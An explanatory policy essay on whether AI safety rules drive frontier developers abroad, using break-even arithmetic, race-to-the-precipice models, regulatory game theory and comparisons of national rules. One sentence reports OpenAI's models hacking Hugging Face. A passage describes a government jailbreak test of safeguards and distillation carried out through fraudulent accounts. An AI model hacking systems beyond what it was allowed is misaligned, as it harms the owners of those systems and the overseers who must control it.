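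Individual staff can leave more easily, since export controls do not stop an engineer from resigning and taking a job in Paris. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China, according to Kahn. The order lasted 18 days, and there is no public count of how many left because of it. People who leave cannot legally take secret code or weights, and Redwood doubts they would remember enough to compete with their former employers. That may be true of a few people, but a whole team could take much of its expertise with it.

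New companies are the hardest for Washington to stop, because a founder who starts abroad has no American chips, weights or bank accounts to move. Such a company would still need chips that depend on American technology, though the United States has generally let European firms buy them. Europe's shortage of investment is a bigger obstacle. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, nevertheless chose Paris for his new company, AMI Labs. He left Meta to work on an alternative to language models, but even if he had been trying to escape American law, Washington would have had little to block using the powers Redwood describes.

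## What a move would do to safety

A rule that drives some AI work abroad can still make the world safer, because it makes the developers who stay more careful, and the work that leaves may be no more dangerous there. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI, but simple arithmetic shows how much work would have to move before a rule did more harm than good.

### The break-even point

Set the expected harm from all frontier development before the rule at 1. (Expected harm is the chance of each kind of damage multiplied by its size.) The rule cuts the harm from each unit of work that stays by a share *r*. A share *m* of the work moves abroad, where each unit does *k* times as much harm as it did before the rule. Total harm is then:

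(1 − m)(1 − r) + mk

The rule backfires if this total is above 1, which happens when *m* is greater than r / (r + k − 1).

Suppose a rule cuts the harm from work that stays by 30%, and work that moves becomes 1.5 times as harmful. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the values of *r*, *m* and *k* below. If 10% of the work moves, total harm is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.78 times what it would be without the rule, a 22% reduction. If half the work moves, total harm is 1.10 times what it would be without the rule, a 10% increase. The table shows how much of the work has to move before a rule increases total harm.

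| Harm the rule removes from work that stays | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 1.5, and the rule still binds movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 17% | 9% | 22% |
| 30% | 100% | 37.5% | 23% | 86% |
| 60% | 100% | 55% | 37.5% | Never |

In the last column, developers that move must still obey the rule because they want to sell in the country that made it. Each unit of moved work then does k(1 − r) times as much harm as before, instead of k times.

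If a rule removes only 10% of the harm, a small amount of leakage cancels the benefit. Weak rules usually give companies less reason to move, though. The worst rule is one that costs developers a lot and prevents little harm.

The formula assumes that all displaced work continues elsewhere, but some of it may stop. If two of 20 training runs move abroad and developers abandon another four, total harm falls to 0.64 of its original level with r = 0.3 and k = 1.5. That figure leaves out the value of any useful models the abandoned runs might have produced.

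The formula also treats all work as equally dangerous before the move. If the least careful developers are the most likely to leave, the share of harm that moves matters more than the share of work. If their work was twice as dangerous as average before the move, the break-even share of work falls from 37.5% to about 19%.

### Borders, oversight and delay

A government that counts only harm to its own residents may reach a different answer. Some dangers leave with the work, as the danger from Uber's test cars did when they went to Tempe. But an engineered virus or a large cyberattack could cross borders, as carbon dioxide from a relocated bitcoin mine does, so sending the work abroad would not protect residents from those harms.

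A government also loses information when a developer leaves. Incident reports and access to models help officials learn which safeguards fail, so they can improve the rule. If the developers with the most advanced models leave, the rule may become less effective even for the companies that stay.

Moving takes time, and the effect of the delay on safety depends on which developers are close behind. A year spent building new data centres would give safety researchers longer to study today's models. But Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so if every American developer were delayed by a year, a Chinese company could overtake them. If only one American developer moved, another would probably take the lead.

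In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them to work on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind after AI began speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

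### What a race does to safety

Many arguments about relocation rest on the fear that developers who escape a rule will force everyone else to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score. The team with the highest score wins. It then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

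A team gets a value of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. Capability is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

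When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the number of teams times their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
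| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about rivals' progress raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances. Relocation alone changes none of the model's inputs, since the same teams are still racing. It would raise the risk if it increased enmity between teams, for instance by moving a developer to a rival power or one of its allies.

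Armstrong and colleagues did not model a regulator, but their assumptions allow a test of a rule that binds only one team. If two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5 without a rule, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a law forces one team to take every precaution, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The unregulated team then wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. It becomes more careful because it is already likely to win, so it gains less from reducing safety further and has more to lose from a disaster.

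That result is striking because the rule makes the regulated team lose its lead, but it depends on two assumptions. The unregulated team must want to avoid a disaster as much as its rival does, and it must not matter to the rest of the world which team wins. Many people who worry about regulatory flight reject the second assumption because they would also count a safe but authoritarian AI as a disaster.

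*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner gains so much that rivals see no value in waiting and risking second place, so they keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. If the model is right, a safety rule in one country would do little to slow developers elsewhere.

### Weak rules in the wrong place

A government that fears driving developers away may regulate only the companies that use their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this compromise can reduce safety even if no developer moves.

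Their economic model has two companies. The creator builds a general-purpose AI system, and the specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The creator makes the system safe to some degree, and the specialist can then make it safer. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's safety costs rise with the square of the amount of safety work it does, so two companies sharing the work can do it more cheaply than one.

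In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, both companies have the same costs, and an equal split of revenue gives these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety level set by creator | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 from the creator, 1.0 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

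If the law sets a safety floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, the creator can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to do the work. The final product then just meets the floor, which is lower than the safety level the companies would have chosen without a law. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor has this effect for any split of the revenue, unless one company takes all of it.

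The two higher floors double safety and increase both companies' profits. Without a law, each company would benefit if both did more for safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The law makes such promises credible, which might help explain why some developers ask for regulation.

The harmful result arises only if the creator can see the specialist's floor in advance and save money by relying on it. Both results also assume that customers pay for safety, that companies always comply and that there is only one regulator. Customers may pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The model also leaves out relocation. A floor that raised profits would give companies no reason to leave, but a government that set the floor too high could still drive them out.

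### How much more dangerous is work elsewhere?

No study has compared an AI developer's safety practices before and after a move, so an estimate of *k* has to start with differences between places. The legal differences are smaller than the phrase "no rules" implies.

| Place | Main safety duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
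| European Union | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, and protect models against theft |
| China | File details of algorithms and complete security assessments for services offered to the public |
| US federal level | No general AI safety law |

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

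China's rules are stricter than many American politicians imply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". Regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed an assessment. But they had dropped a plan to license every service before launch, and later approvals were quicker. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

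China's AI rules focus heavily on what public chatbots tell their users and do much less about models that companies keep for their own research. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. It could therefore be easy to run a dangerous experiment in China even if it is difficult to launch a chatbot there.

Published safety practice varies as much between companies as between countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. Companies score higher if they publish their policies, which may disadvantage Chinese developers that report mainly to their government. But Anthropic and Meta are both based in the San Francisco Bay Area,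 so location cannot explain the gap between them. A careful developer that moved would probably keep most of its safety practices.

A US government evaluation found a much larger difference in safeguards. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models it was compared with answered 8%. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China, but it described its tests in enough detail for others to check them.

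A model that answers twelve times as many malicious requests causes less than twelve times as much harm, because many of those answers would not help an attacker much, and a less capable model usually gives less dangerous help. The test also compared different companies, whereas a developer that relocates would bring its own safeguards. If harm did rise twelvefold, a rule that cut harm by 30% would backfire once 3% of the work moved, so the real threshold is higher.

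For a move from California to Texas, *k* is probably close to 1, since the company, its customers and most of its legal duties would stay the same. Building a data centre in the Gulf might raise *k* somewhat, mainly because a foreign government could gain access to the site or the models. If a rule made American developers lose business to a Chinese company with weak safeguards, *k* could be well above 2, although no developer would have relocated. Estimating *k* for European developers is harder because the Future of Life Institute did not grade Mistral.

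### Copying without moving

AI capabilities can also spread without any developer moving. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can learn much of what the stronger one can do without the developer having to discover how to do it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

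A distilled model need not have the original's safeguards, because its developer decides whether to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Leaked models are a similar problem. Abiri's example is Meta's first Llama model, which leaked in March 2023 and led to many modified versions. He also cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost $4.6 million that year but only $450,000 by 2022. A follower can therefore often catch up for much less than the leader spent.

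Copying weakens the case for avoiding rules to stay ahead, because when the leader advances faster, its followers get better models to copy. It also makes security rules more valuable. Requiring developers to prevent theft and detect fraudulent accounts reduces harm from developers that the rules don't cover, a benefit the break-even formula leaves out. However, a developer in a country without such rules could become the easiest one to copy, so even one departure might do a lot of damage.

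### Would rules give up influence over safety?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe "AGI racing", the view that a country should avoid rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow its competitors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities. Senator Ted Cruz took a similar position in 2025, when he argued for beating China through innovation instead of "European-style regulations".

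*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that careful developers can improve the whole industry by example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This influence is stronger when the careful company is in the lead. A national law that slowed the most careful developers could therefore make other companies less safe, even if nobody moved.

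Amodei still supports legislation. He opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's account of his company's influence could be right, but it suits Anthropic, and he offers little evidence of how much safer other companies became.

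Abiri disputes the broader claim that countries must give up safety rules to win. He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

His evidence on the first point is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. By March 2026 the lead was 2.7%. American developers have kept a small lead by continuing to improve, so "temporary" is only partly right. A small lead supports both sides of the argument, because it is less valuable than a large one, but a rule that causes even a short delay could end it.

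Abiri argues that rules need not slow developers, but his evidence is mixed. He is right that China regulates its own companies, which undermines the claim that any American rule would give it an advantage. He also cites a British programme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more money, but they had volunteered for a programme meant to help them, so the result is weak evidence about compulsory safety tests. He says investment flows toward regulated markets, but European venture deals fell after the GDPR. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, and gives American banking regulation as an example.

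Abiri's argument about security is stronger. If a developer builds a model that helps people make biological weapons, and others can steal or copy it, the developer's own country is also in danger. Being ahead helps only if the leader uses the time to build defences or can keep the model secure. These are good reasons to reject deregulation as a general strategy, but they cannot establish that a particular rule would do more good than harm, because that depends on how much harm the rule prevents and how many developers avoid it.

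Companies also give reasons other than regulation for moving abroad. In its 2025 advice to the White House, which Abiri quotes, Anthropic warned that developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States did not supply enough energy.

### Rules that reach developers abroad

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply, look for a way around the rule, or leave the market, and the government decides whether to pursue those avoiding it. The three scholars expect one of four outcomes when many governments play this game at once, and each would affect leakage differently.

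| Outcome | What happens | Effect on a developer that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage | It can escape some duties |
| Harmonisation | Countries agree on similar rules | It finds similar duties elsewhere |
| Brussels effect | Companies follow one large market's rules everywhere | It still follows the strict rules |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on separate rules and products | It may have to give up a market |

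Market-access rules aim for the Brussels effect. In the example with r = 0.3 and k = 1.5, applying the whole rule to developers abroad raises the break-even share from 37.5% to 86%. If only half the rule's benefit reaches them, the share rises only to 52%. Such a shortfall is realistic because a regulator may find it hard to check how a foreign company trained a model, and sales rules can miss models kept for internal use.

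A country that controls the supply of chips can regulate companies that have no interest in selling there. The United States already decides which foreign data centres can get the best chips, and it could also require those data centres to meet safety standards. It could probably also stop an American developer from leaving. These powers would be most useful for enforcing a federal safety law.

Abiri doubts that chip controls can preserve a lead. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found the controls did not harm their innovation, and notes that Chinese developers invented efficient methods when they were short of chips. But AI developers can lack chips even while chip companies keep innovating. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Chip controls may therefore give the United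 States leverage for some years, though they could also increase the hostility that makes races more dangerous.

Standards agreed between countries would deal with arbitrage most directly, because developers could no longer escape their duties by moving. An agreement on frontier training could start with very few countries, since the United States and China host nearly all of it. The difficulty is convincing each side that the other will comply.

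Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this problem with two companies. Each earns more if its technology is ahead, but the risk of a disaster that ruins both rises as the more advanced company goes further. A company that stops can't restart. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until the disaster happens.

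The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. When each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh are concerned with information about whether a rival has stopped. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors could confirm that each developer was obeying the limits without revealing how advanced its models were. A move to a country without inspectors would especially harm such an agreement, because the companies that stayed could no longer tell whether the one that left was complying.

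Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is an attempt at this kind of monitoring. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators, and Amodei also welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither measure would yet let one country verify what the other's developers are training. Past international agreements have also been modest. According to Abiri, the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first global AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again.

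Lancieri and colleagues think worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of security and economic power. They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the article they summarise, describes a trade-off in which accepting different national rules leaves room for arbitrage, while forcing every company to follow local rules splits the market and raises costs.

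They also warn that countries could agree on weak rules because companies have captured their governments. In the illustrative model, a worldwide standard that cut harm by only 5% would cause no leakage but leave 95% of the harm. A single country's rule that cut harm by 30% would leave 78% of it, even if a tenth of the work moved abroad and became 50% more dangerous.
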